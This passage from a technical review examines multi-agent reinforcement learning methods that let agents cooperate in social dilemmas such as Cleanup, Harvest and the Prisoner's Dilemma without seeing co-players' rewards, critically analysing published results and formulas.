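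Even in the groups that reached 17, the same two agents earned 10 and the same three lost 1 in every episode. To spread these losses, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes. The ledger reduces the gains an agent learns from when that agent has been ahead. With the ledger, inequity-averse SRR agents took turns at the door, and the poorest averaged 1.27 per episode instead of −1. The total fell to 13.1 because the agents didn't coordinate who would pull the lever. Each pulled it at the first step with probability of about 0.35, and exactly three did so in 18% of episodes, the rate expected if they chose independently.

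#### Cleanup

The table gives results for groups of five agents. The lowest return in each group shows whether an agent did the work without getting a share of the apples.

| Social term | Source of others' rewards | Where it enters | Apples gathered | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | Reward | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates | Reward | 1,512 | 0 |
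| Benevolence | Estimates | Policy update | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | Reward | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates with look-ahead | Reward | 1,353 | 252 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates | Policy update | 590 | 40 |

The benevolent agents with true rewards split into eaters and cleaners. The two lowest earners did 96% of the cleaning, while the highest earner ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. The inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead gathered about 12% fewer apples, though this difference may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the benevolent group is 1,530 ± 289. Each inequity-averse agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the group shared the cleaning far more evenly. Its two lowest earners did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split.

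Comparing the second and third rows is the clearest test of whether estimates can replace true rewards, because both groups use the same social term in the same place. The two groups gathered almost the same number of apples, and the poorest agent in each ended with nothing, so the estimates preserved both the cooperation and the inequality.

The better division under inequity aversion probably comes more from the look-ahead than from the estimates. Mohamed and colleagues report that the look-ahead doubled the number of apples, so without it the agents using estimates gathered roughly 680, fewer than the 964 gathered with true rewards. They argue that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten seem too well off compared with a cleaner, so strong guilt stops it from eating. But accurate estimates would have the same effect, and the look-ahead could correct it in both cases. In the full-view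 experiments, they didn't give the look-ahead to agents with true rewards.

The results with seven agents are harder to explain. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards gathered 1,069 apples even without the look-ahead, while those that used true rewards gathered 345. The two methods should behave alike if the estimates are accurate. But tuning had given them different penalty weights, so the gap may be due more to inequity aversion's sensitivity to its settings than to the source of the rewards.

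#### Harvest

In Harvest, agents with access to others' true rewards earned more in total. Each group had seven agents. The last column shows the average step at which they ate an apple in a 1,000-step episode, and a higher number means more restraint.

| Agents | Collective return | Poorest agent | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 28 | 46 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 195 |
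| SVO, true rewards | 744 | 3 | 349 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 416 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates with look-ahead | 271 | 0.3 | 77 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 88 |
| Selfish, with rescaled rewards | 302 | 31 | 108 |

The benevolent SRA agents had no access to other agents' rewards, yet they earned twice as much as selfish learners. When one of them strips a patch, its critic assigns a lower value to its co-players' positions, so the algorithm reinforces the action less. The benevolent group with access to others' true rewards earned more, but one agent took about 560 of the group's total of 657.

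The reward model's estimates are weakest in this game. The model is a small addition to the policy's network and relies on image features that the network learned for choosing actions. The fine of 50 for being hit by a beam also dominates the model's training, because an error in predicting a fine adds far more to its loss than an error in predicting an apple.

The last row is a control in which agents ignore their co-players and only rescale their own rewards. Its poorest agent had a higher return than the poorest agent in any other group, so a high return for the poorest agent is not by itself evidence of a social preference. The benevolent SRA agents' extra restraint is better evidence, since they earned 416 in total, compared with 302 for the control.

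#### Why did inequity aversion fail in Harvest?

The return of −1,935 for inequity-averse agents with true rewards seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who found in 2018 that aversion to being behind improved cooperation in Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues say their agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The variation between runs suggests that these two behaviours occurred in different runs. The 95% interval is ±4,576, almost exactly what seven runs near 0 and one near −15,500 would give. Since each hit lowers the combined return of the shooter and the target by 51, that one run would have had about 300 hits per episode.

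Both outcomes make sense if every agent is averse to being behind. A fined agent falls far behind, which gives it a reason to fire back. In the 2018 experiments, one averse agent among selfish ones was enough to help, and the selfish agents it targeted had no such reason to retaliate. Where retaliation is likely, an agent that eats also risks moving ahead and losing 50, so not eating at all may be safest.

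The agents in the new experiments may also have had trouble punishing the right co-player. Their policies don't receive the traces as inputs, and all co-players look the same colour to them. An agent could see a co-player overeating, but it couldn't see who had earned the most. Hughes and colleagues' agents may have been able to, since they could observe everyone's smoothed rewards at every step. The two studies also differ in group size, learning algorithm and how much of the map agents see, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

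The comparison therefore doesn't show that true rewards harm inequity-averse agents. Tuning gave the agents that used estimates a weaker penalty for earning less than others, and Mohamed and colleagues say this left them little reason to fire. The benevolent agents that used estimates also averaged −1,604, with an equally wide interval, so disastrous runs weren't limited to agents with true rewards or to inequity-averse agents.

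#### Seeing part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues repeated the Cleanup and Harvest experiments with each observation limited to a 15 × 15 window. Benevolent SRA agents still cooperated. In Cleanup, they gathered about 1,280 apples without memory in their networks, as they had with the full view, and 1,725 with it. Agents given others' true rewards gathered about 1,900 without memory and 2,196 with it, but their poorest agent was again left with nothing. In Harvest, the SRA agents earned 646 without memory and 482 with it, while selfish learners earned 187.

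Inequity-averse SRR agents, which had shared the work best in Cleanup, now gathered nothing without a memory and only about 400 apples with one. Their reward estimates were still very accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. Removing the look-ahead raised the return from 0 to 111. Adding it to agents with true rewards reduced the apples they gathered from 573 to 0.

The look-ahead fails because the critic has to estimate a co-player's prospects from a small window showing another part of the map. If the estimate is wrong, the agent responds to a difference that doesn't exist. The reward model's task is easier because an apple disappearing under a co-player looks much the same anywhere on the map.

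SRA averages the scores of all co-players, so an action's effect on any one of them counts for less as the group grows. In Escape Room, benevolent SRA agents reached at least two thirds of the best total with up to ten agents, but earned nothing with twelve.

### Swapping roles in a value function

Morri and colleagues also use an agent's own experience to estimate how its co-player fares, but they work with values instead of rewards. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), is for two players. Each agent has a critic, Q, that estimates its own return from the state, its own action and the co-player's action. The agent also learns to predict what the co-player will do alongside each action it might take, using one network to summarise the interaction so far and another to make the prediction from that summary.

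To cooperate, the agent replaces its critic's estimate with

Q(own action, co-player's action) + α × Q(predicted co-player's action, own action)

For the second term, the agent swaps the two players' roles and calculates what it would earn if it made the co-player's predicted move and the co-player made the agent's.

The calculation is easy to follow in a single round of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and α = 1.

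| Agent's action | Predicted action | Own value | Swapped value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent would get the same totals by adding the co-player's actual payoff to its own. Cooperation is better in both cases when α is above one third. The agent never reads the co-player's payoff, but in a symmetric game it can get that payoff from its own critic by swapping its action with the co-player's.

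The formula is less clearly a change of perspective when agents have positions on a map because, as printed, it exchanges the actions but not the state. If the agent is in the orchard and its co-player is at the river, the second term represents what would happen if the agent made a cleaning move while still in the orchard. Bussmann and colleagues' swap also exchanges the positions.

#### Switching to punishment

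An agent that always uses this rule is easy to exploit. Morri and colleagues therefore also train a defecting policy, which subtracts the swapped value instead of adding it, and so favors actions that raise its own return and lower the co-player's. In the example, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 4 − 0 = 4, and cooperating is worth 3 − 3 = 0.

The agent starts with its cooperative policy. After each step, it compares the value of what happened with the value it would have expected if the co-player had followed the agent's own cooperative policy. It adds any shortfall to a running total, which can't fall below zero. If the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

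The swapped term doesn't depend on the co-player's latest action, so it cancels out of this comparison. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defection against the cooperating agent therefore adds the agent's own loss, 3 − 0 = 3, to the total. Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent instead estimates how much its partner gained, which requires the partner's rewards in training.

If one defection triggers three rounds of punishment, a co-player who defects gets at most 7 over the four rounds, compared with 12 for cooperating throughout. Even a selfish learner therefore has a reason to cooperate.

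#### Does the method need the co-player's policy?

Morri and colleagues say that RQA needs neither the co-player's rewards nor its policy, but their formula for training the agent's policy uses the co-player's real policy. The formula averages the critic's values over that policy to estimate the agent's own return from an action, and uses the modelled response only in the swapped term. Elsewhere, Morri and colleagues say that the agent has no access to the co-player's real policy, which is why the switching test uses the agent's own policy instead.

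As printed, RQA uses the co-player's policy during training, but not its rewards. A designer could use the modelled response in both places, but errors in the model would then also distort the agent's estimate of its own return.

#### Results with two copies and with a selfish learner

When RQA agents played copies of themselves, they reached the highest possible joint reward in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. The joint reward is highest when both name 10, but each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, so selfish reasoning leads both down to 2.

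QMIX, which learns from the team's total reward, didn't reach the best result in any of these games. This is surprising in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the total is 2 if neither player cooperates and rises by 2 for each player that does. QMIX can represent that total exactly, so its failure probably reflects how it trained and is only weak evidence that an agent's own reward is a better basis for cooperation than shared rewards.

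Morri and colleagues then paired RQA agents with PPO learners, which had the lowest joint reward when they played copies of themselves. They tested one switching agent that had learned both policies in advance and another that was still learning them.

| Game | Best joint reward | Two PPO learners | Always-cooperative RQA, PPO | Switching RQA with PPO, trained in advance | Switching RQA with PPO, still learning |
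|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 0.7, 3.7 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 2.9, 3.8 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 4.9, 8.5 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The always-cooperative agent earned 0.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. With the switch, the pair reached almost exactly the best joint reward of 6, even when the RQA agent was still learning. Punishment made cooperation more rewarding than defection for a co-player that maximized only its own reward.

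The switch was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-agent version of Cleanup on a 4 × 5 grid. Agents can zap each other out of the game for five rounds. The joint reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 18 for a PPO learner paired with an always-cooperative RQA agent, and 16 for a PPO learner paired with a switching agent. These differences are within the variation between runs. The switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the always-cooperative one. Its co-player cleaned somewhat more, but couldn't clean while it was out of the game.

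When playing copies of themselves in CleanUp-Lite, RQA agents earned the highest joint reward and divided it very evenly. But two kinds of selfish learner did about as well as QMIX, so CleanUp-Lite seems to be a milder dilemma than the larger game.

### What the agents still have to see

Both methods use a lot of other information in place of the co-player's reward. Morri and colleagues' agents see the full state and both players' actions. They need this information during play as well as in training, because a switching agent has to notice when its co-player defects. The method also covers only two players, so the agent always knows whom to punish.

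When each agent can see only part of the map, Mohamed and colleagues' agents still receive all of their co-players' observations and actions, even from co-players on the other side of the map. An agent that watched from its own position would miss much of this information. The experiments therefore show that agents can cooperate without receiving others' rewards, but not that they can do so using only what they themselves see.

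In the example of cars from competing manufacturers, a company that won't share its car's reward may be just as unwilling to share the car's camera recordings, and it could falsify either. In a simulator, a designer can supply all the observations, but could usually supply the rewards too. Mohamed and colleagues' method requires co-players' observations only during training. After that, each policy acts on its own observations alone.

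### When tastes differ

An agent can accurately infer a co-player's reward from a model of its own only if the same events are worth the same to both. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition in their Cleanup experiment, where two agents valued apples at 2 instead of 1. Each agent still judged every apple by what apples were worth to itself.

Suppose two agents, one of each type, have each eaten ten apples, and their real rewards are 20 and 10. The first agent estimates that both have 20, and the second estimates that both have 10, so neither detects any inequality. An inequity-averse agent using these estimates would try to equalise apples rather than rewards.

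In the experiment, agents that estimated others' rewards still divided the return more evenly than agents with true rewards. Among benevolent agents, the lowest return was 101 with estimates in the policy update and 1 with true rewards. Among inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead, it was 224 with estimates and 117 with true rewards. But even the agents with true rewards, which could see that some agents valued apples more, didn't act on that difference. In every group, agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended with about twice the return. The experiment therefore can't show whether wrong estimates would mislead agents that would otherwise take the difference into account.

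Morri and colleagues also tried unequal payoffs. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, one player kept the usual payoffs, while the other got 9 for exploiting a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −4 for being exploited. RQA agents still learned to cooperate. Morri and colleagues say it is enough for both players to rank the four outcomes in the same order. But with α at 1, mutual cooperation must also be worth more than the average of exploiting and being exploited, a condition that the usual definition of a social dilemma includes. If an agent's own payoffs were 10, 3, 2 and 0 in the same order as above, defecting against a cooperator would be worth 10 + 0 and cooperating only 3 + 3, so the "cooperative" policy would defect.

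Neither experiment covers agents with different preferences. Suppose a red berry is worth 2 to one agent and 1 to its co-player, while a green berry is worth 1 to the agent and 2 to the co-player. A generous agent that judged its co-player's rewards by its own would leave the red berries for the co-player and eat the green ones. Each would then get 1 per berry instead of 2, but the agent would estimate that its co-player was getting 2. If the co-player instead disliked red berries, an inequity-averse agent might fine it for eating them, because the agent would wrongly estimate that the co-player was getting ahead.

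An agent also can't recognise that something rewards another agent if it has never been rewarded for the same thing. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat has no use for. Likewise, a robot that has never needed food would see no loss in keeping a cat from its bowl.

Punishment can fail in the same way. An RQA agent expects mutual defection to hurt its co-player because it hurts the agent itself. If the co-player got 3.5 for mutual defection and 3 for mutual cooperation, the switch to defection would reward the co-player, and both players could end up defecting permanently.

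Bussmann and colleagues suggest applying an agent's own standards only to rewards that most agents are likely to share, such as those for avoiding physical harm, and letting others signal when they have suffered a large loss. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own reward model and correct it by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *EMOTE* (2023) already uses this method to estimate another agent's rewards. It works only if the other agent's behaviour reflects its rewards. The cat and the human in Bussmann and colleagues' tests moved at random, so watching them would have revealed nothing about their rewards.

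## Can agents cooperate using only their own rewards?

Some methods drop the social term instead of estimating co-players' rewards to compute it. Each agent acts on its own reward, so any cooperation has to come from the learning rule, from what the agent can see of its co-players' behaviour, or from an extra reward unrelated to how others fare. Ordinary selfish learners also use only their own rewards, and they usually defect in the games above, but game theorists have found rules that do better with the same information or less.

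### Uncoupled learning

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) defines a learning process as uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy without using the other players' payoff functions. A player may still use its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies. A selfish policy-gradient learner is uncoupled, but LOLA and Nash Q-learning are not, because they use the co-players' rewards.

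Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled process reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. The theorem covers processes in which strategies change smoothly and each player's change depends only on the current strategies and that player's own payoffs.

One example has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each player gets a reward of 1 for differing and 0 for matching. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action half the time.

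1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that one of its two ways of differing from player 1 is worth 1.083 instead of 1. In the new equilibrium, player 1 chooses its first action 52% of the time, and the other two players stay at 50%.
2. A process that reaches this equilibrium must leave player 1 at 52% when the others are at 50%.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. Its rule must therefore also leave it at 52% in the original game, where it should return to 50%.

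The same argument applies to the other players, so if one player alone drifts from the equilibrium, its rule does not move it back. For the equilibrium to be stable, these effects would have to add up to a negative number, but they add up to zero.

Despite the theorem, uncoupled processes can reach correlated equilibria. They can also reach Nash equilibria in some families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by ruling out dominated actions. Some uncoupled processes stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time, although they keep leaving it. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use a longer memory of past play. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies random processes.

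The theorem's main limit for studying cooperation is that it is about reaching a Nash equilibrium, which may not be the desired outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, uncoupled learners can find the equilibrium by ruling out dominated actions, but that equilibrium is mutual defection. The theorem doesn't settle whether players with private payoffs can learn to cooperate.

### A rule that finds the highest total

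*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives a rule by which players can cooperate using only their own payoffs. Each player sees only its own actions and payoffs. It doesn't see the other players' actions or know how those actions affect its payoff.

Payoffs run from 0 to just below 1. Each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and it is in one of two states, which Marden and colleagues call content and discontent. The designer chooses a small number ε and a number c that is larger than the number of players. In each round:

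- A content player repeats its benchmark action with probability 1 − ε^c. Otherwise it tries another action at random.
- A discontent player picks any of its actions at random.
- A content player whose action and payoff both match its benchmarks stays content. In all other cases, the player takes its latest action and payoff u as its new benchmarks. It then becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), and otherwise discontent.

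A player is therefore more likely to settle on an action if the payoff is high. The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates how this leads to cooperation. Dividing its payoffs by five gives 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.8 for exploiting the other player, 0 for being exploited, and 0.2 for mutual defection. Suppose ε is 0.01, c is 3, and both players are content with defecting.

1. Both keep defecting and getting 0.2. In each round, each player has a one in a million chance of trying cooperation.
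2. Suppose player 1 tries it. Its payoff falls to 0 and player 2's rises to 0.8, so neither payoff matches its benchmark. Player 1 becomes content with a probability of only 0.01, and player 2 with a probability of about 0.4.
3. Player 1 is now probably discontent and acts at random. Player 2's payoff keeps changing as a result, so it soon becomes discontent too.
4. Once both are discontent, all four combinations of actions are equally likely. The chance that both players settle on the combination they have just played is ε^(1−u₁) × ε^(1−u₂), which equals ε^(2 − total payoff).

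Multiplying the two probabilities adds the payoffs in the exponent. The players are therefore most likely to settle on the combination with the highest total payoff, although neither knows the total.

The table shows how often the two players settle on each outcome, counting only rounds in which both settle at once. They then stay at each outcome for about the same length of time, so these frequencies are also roughly the shares of time they spend at each one.

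| ε | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average rounds until a settled pair tries something new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 41% | 8% | 500 |
| 0.01 | 75% | 24% | 2% | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | 88% | 11% | 0.4% | 500 million |

Marden and colleagues prove that as ε shrinks towards zero, the share of time players spend at the outcome with the highest total approaches 100%, whether or not that outcome is a Nash equilibrium. This is compatible with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem because the rule is designed to reach a different outcome and uses random experiments.

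#### The price of the rule

A smaller ε makes cooperation more reliable, but a pair that has settled on mutual defection then takes far longer to leave it, as the last column of the table shows. *Achieving Pareto Optimality In Games Via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) proposes a rule whose expected loss compared with the best outcome grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The rule requires each agent to give a one-bit signal of whether it is satisfied, which brings back some of the communication that token exchange relies on.

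All players must also follow the rule. Suppose player 2 breaks it by refusing to settle for less than 0.8. Player 2 defects, and whenever player 1 becomes content with defecting, player 2 switches actions until player 1 is discontent again. Each time player 1 cooperates and gets 0, it has a 1% chance of becoming content with that payoff. Once it does, it will keep cooperating with a defector for about a million rounds.

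The game must also link the players. Whatever everyone is doing, any group that leaves someone out must be able to change the payoff of at least one player outside it by changing its own actions. Marden and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. Player 1 gets 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 gets 1/4 if both choose A, 3/4 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The total payoff is highest when both choose B, but the players can also spend much of their time choosing A, because a discontent player 2 can't change player 1's payoff. A factory that pollutes a river is like player 1 if the people downstream can't affect its profits.

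The rule also assumes that the same actions always give exactly the same payoffs. With noisy payoffs, a content player would keep seeing changes that nobody caused and becoming discontent. Games like Cleanup don't fit this assumption, because the reward for an action depends on the state of the map. Marden and colleagues apply the rule to a wind farm, where the turbines affect one another's power in ways that engineers can't predict well. They treat the wind as constant, and a single operator could make every turbine follow the rule.

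### Cooperating while one's own reward is high enough

In longer games, an agent can use its average reward to judge whether its partner is cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, give the agent a cooperative policy and a defecting one. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above a threshold

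T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

and otherwise defects. ρ_CC is the agent's average reward per step when both cooperate, and ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates and its partner defects. α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, an α of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7. Suppose the partner defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. The agent's average reward is 0, which is below the threshold, so it defects and gets 4 in each of the next three rounds. Its average rises to 2, then 2.67, then 3, and it returns to cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer call the partner's cooperation during those three rounds "giving flowers to apologize". A partner that never stops defecting gets 4 once and 1 in every later round.

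Leniency lets a partner defect in slightly under 10% of rounds without being punished, because the agent's average stays above 2.7. But the partner can't gain much more than this. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if the partner pushes the agent's long-run average below the threshold, the partner's own long-run average will be no higher than under mutual defection. If the partner always cooperates, both players' averages approach the reward for mutual cooperation. The proof assumes that average rewards eventually settle at a level that doesn't depend on where the game started.

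The method doesn't need the partner's rewards during play, but it does need them in training. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained the cooperative policies on the sum of both players' rewards, and the defecting policies on each player's own. They then simulated games between these policies and set the threshold using only the agent's own rewards from those games. Without the partner's rewards in training, the agent would have no cooperative policy to switch to. A designer could perhaps train one by another method, such as Reciprocal Q-Augmentation.

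#### A partner on the other side of a lake

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the method in a game called Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Fish appear young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. Catching a young fish earns a reward of 1 and catching a mature one earns 3, so both agents do better if each leaves the young fish for its partner. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat wouldn't work because it relies on seeing the partner's actions. The agents that tracked their own rewards cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

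Peysakhovich and Lerer trained the cooperative policies with a policy-gradient method that had no critic, because agents with a critic didn't learn to cooperate, even with access to both agents' rewards. They suspect this happened because an agent sees the same thing on its side of the lake whether it eats a young fish or lets it swim away. The critic then gives both situations the same value, although the partner is about to gain 3 if the fish swam away.

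#### When chance hides defection

The method can fail when payoffs are noisy. In one version of the video game Pong, for example, a player who scores gets 1 and the other loses 2, so the players do best together if nobody scores. In a risky version, the other player loses 20 with a probability of 10% and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2, but the agent usually loses nothing when its partner scores, so it doesn't notice.

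The table's fourth column compares the reward an agent gets against a defector with what it would have got by defecting too. The last column shows how much a partner gains by cooperating with the agent instead of defecting.

| Game | Strategy | Reward with a copy of itself | Against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Always cooperates | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
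| | Watches own reward | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| | Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky | Always cooperates | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| | Watches own reward | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| | Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, an agent that watched its own reward did as well as a tit-for-tat agent and took much less computation. In the risky game, a partner did better by defecting against this agent. The tit-for-tat agent was hardly affected, because it estimates the average consequences of each action instead of waiting for the outcome.

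The size of the noise explains this result. In the ordinary game, an agent that always cooperates loses about 24 to a defector, which is the loss from 12 points scored against it. In the risky game, 12 points produce the same average loss, but with a standard deviation of about 21 and a 28% chance that the agent loses nothing, so defection is hard to tell from bad luck. After 100 points, the average loss would be 200 and the standard deviation only 60, so the method needs longer games when payoffs are noisier. More leniency would reduce false accusations, but it would also let defectors take more from the agent before it responds.

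Longer games don't help if an outside event lowers rewards for the whole game. If disease halved the number of fish in the lake, each agent would wrongly conclude that its partner had defected. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that agents could compare their rewards, because a shared misfortune doesn't change their ratio, but this requires access to the partner's reward during play. In a larger group, an agent also couldn't tell from a low average reward which co-player had defected.

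### Changing what a co-player learns

An agent can also influence what its partner learns. LOLA does this by using the partner's reward to predict the partner's next learning step. Without that reward, an agent could keep the same policy for many episodes while the partner learns, and see how its own reward changes.

In the earlier LOLA example, agent 1 returns its partner's cooperation with probability k, and agent 2 cooperates with probability q. Agent 1's average payoff is 1 + (3 − k)q. Suppose q starts at 0.5 and agent 2's learning changes it by 0.1 × (3k − 1) after each episode.

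| k | Agent 1's payoff in the first episode | Agent 1's average over 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.16 |

Agent 1 earns more in the first episode if it returns less cooperation, but it earns much less over twenty episodes because agent 2 learns to stop cooperating. An agent can therefore learn to reciprocate by comparing its own total rewards over many episodes, without observing its partner's reward. This requires much more experience, since each trial takes twenty episodes, and the partner must be learning throughout.

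Meulemans and colleagues study agents of this kind in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. According to Morri and colleagues, these agents cooperate by taking account of how others learn and shaping that learning, including in sequential social dilemmas.

An agent that looks far ahead may not share the gains equally. In the example, with enough episodes, agent 1 does best by choosing a k just above one third, the point at which agent 2 starts learning to cooperate. This gives agent 1 nearly 3.67 per round and leaves agent 2 with barely more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The result resembles the extortion that Meulemans and colleagues found among far-sighted LOLA agents.

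### Learning a reputation

In larger groups, an agent often meets partners it knows little about. If agents tell one another how others have behaved, an agent that defects may lose the cooperation of co-players it hasn't met yet, which gives even a selfish learner a reason to cooperate. Earlier methods fixed the rules for judging others in advance or rewarded agents for having a good reputation. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces COOPER, a method in which agents learn both how to judge others and how to use these judgements.

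Each agent rates every other agent between −1 and 1 and shares its ratings with its neighbours in a network. In each round, the program pairs agents at random.

1. One neural network combines the agent's ratings with those of its neighbours.
2. The policy chooses an action from the agent's observation and the combined ratings.
3. Another network updates the agent's rating of its partner, based on what both did in their last two meetings.

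The agent trains all three parts to increase its own reward. The design doesn't define a high rating as good, so agents have to learn what the ratings mean. For agents that join a group with existing rules, Song and colleagues add a term that rewards them for agreeing with their neighbours' ratings.

In the main test, the donation game, an agent can give up 0.3 reward to give its partner 0.5. Song and colleagues put one COOPER agent among nine programmed agents that defect unless their partner's rating is above 0.5. The programmed agents raise a partner's rating by 0.25 each time it cooperates, so a newcomer rated 0 can pass the threshold by cooperating three times with the same agent, even without gossip. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate with agents that were still defecting against it until they began to cooperate too. It then gave them high ratings, and as these ratings spread, the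 programmed agents also began to cooperate with one another.

When all the agents learned from scratch, the results depended heavily on the conditions. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in networks where a few agents have many neighbours and most have few.

| Agents | Starting ratings | Gossip | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All 0 | Honest | 73% |
| 10 | All −1 | Honest | 56% |
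| 10 | Random | Honest | 48% |
| 10 | All 1 | Honest | 38% |
| 10 | All 0 | Agents may manipulate it | 47% |
| 30 | All 0 | Honest | 40% |
| 60 | All 0 | Honest | 34% |

Song and colleagues suggest that cooperation is lower in larger groups because gossip has to travel further. But the larger groups trained for the same number of steps as the small one, so they may have needed more training. Cooperation never developed when agents had no network for judging their own meetings, and it was less common without gossip.

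Agents in a fully connected group learned an odd rule, which Song and colleagues illustrate with two agents. Each agent lowers its rating of the other by about 1 after cooperating, raises it by about 1 after defecting, and cooperates if the rating is above −0.3. The agents therefore alternate between mutual cooperation, worth 0.2 to each, and mutual defection, worth nothing.

Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium. An agent that defects once and then returns to the rule gets 0.5 and then −0.3, for a total of 0.2, the same as if it had followed the rule. But in this illustration, an agent's rating of its partner depends on the agent's own last action, regardless of what the partner did. A partner that always defected would alternate between 0.5 and 0, averaging 0.25 per round, compared with 0.1 for following the rule. The ratings coordinate the two agents' actions but don't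 punish defection, so the rule isn't an equilibrium.

COOPER agents don't need access to other agents' rewards, but they must see their partners' actions and receive their neighbours' ratings. False ratings could harm cooperation much as false reward reports can. Song and colleagues suggest that agents could learn how far to trust each neighbour by comparing its ratings with what they later see for themselves.

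### Rewarding influence over others

Another approach gives agents an extra reward for affecting what their co-players do. Jaques and colleagues introduced this method, called social influence, in 2019. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, use a version in which agent i's influence reward is

c_i = Σ D_KL[p(a_j | a_i, o_i) ‖ p(a_j | o_i)]

The sum covers the co-players j that the agent can see. The first probability is the agent's prediction of co-player j's action given what the agent did, and the second is its prediction without that information. D_KL measures how much the two predictions differ and is zero if they are the same. The agent learns to make these predictions by watching its co-players' actions, and it trains on its own reward plus a multiple of c_i.

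Suppose an agent signals half the time, and its co-player goes to clean the river with probability 0.9 after a signal and 0.1 otherwise. Averaged over both cases, the probability is 0.5. The influence reward for signalling is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

Now suppose the agent fires a fining beam half the time, and its co-player runs away from the apples with the same probabilities. The influence reward is again 0.37. The formula measures how much an agent changes its co-players' actions, but not whether the change is good or bad for them. Whether influence leads to cooperation therefore depends on the game. The reward can encourage help if helping others is the easiest way to influence them, but it can equally encourage threats or obstruction.

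### Own rewards compared with reward sharing

Xiang and colleagues compared methods of both kinds in Cleanup and Harvest, using groups of five agents that each saw a 15 × 15 window. They call a method self-supervised if each agent relies only on its own observations.

- Selfish agents learned from their own rewards.
- Curious agents got an extra reward when they failed to predict what they would observe next. In another version, the extra reward was for failing to predict their own reward.
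- Influential agents got the social influence reward.
- SVO agents used McKee and colleagues' formula. In some groups all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied.
- MAPPO agents shared one policy and one critic, which saw the full state of the game in training.

In Cleanup, the SVO and MAPPO agents all earned more than the self-supervised ones. SVO agents with varied targets did best, by what Xiang and colleagues call a large margin. Curiosity and influence improved only slightly on selfish learning. Influential agents did about as well as curious ones, so a motive that concerns other agents had no clear advantage.

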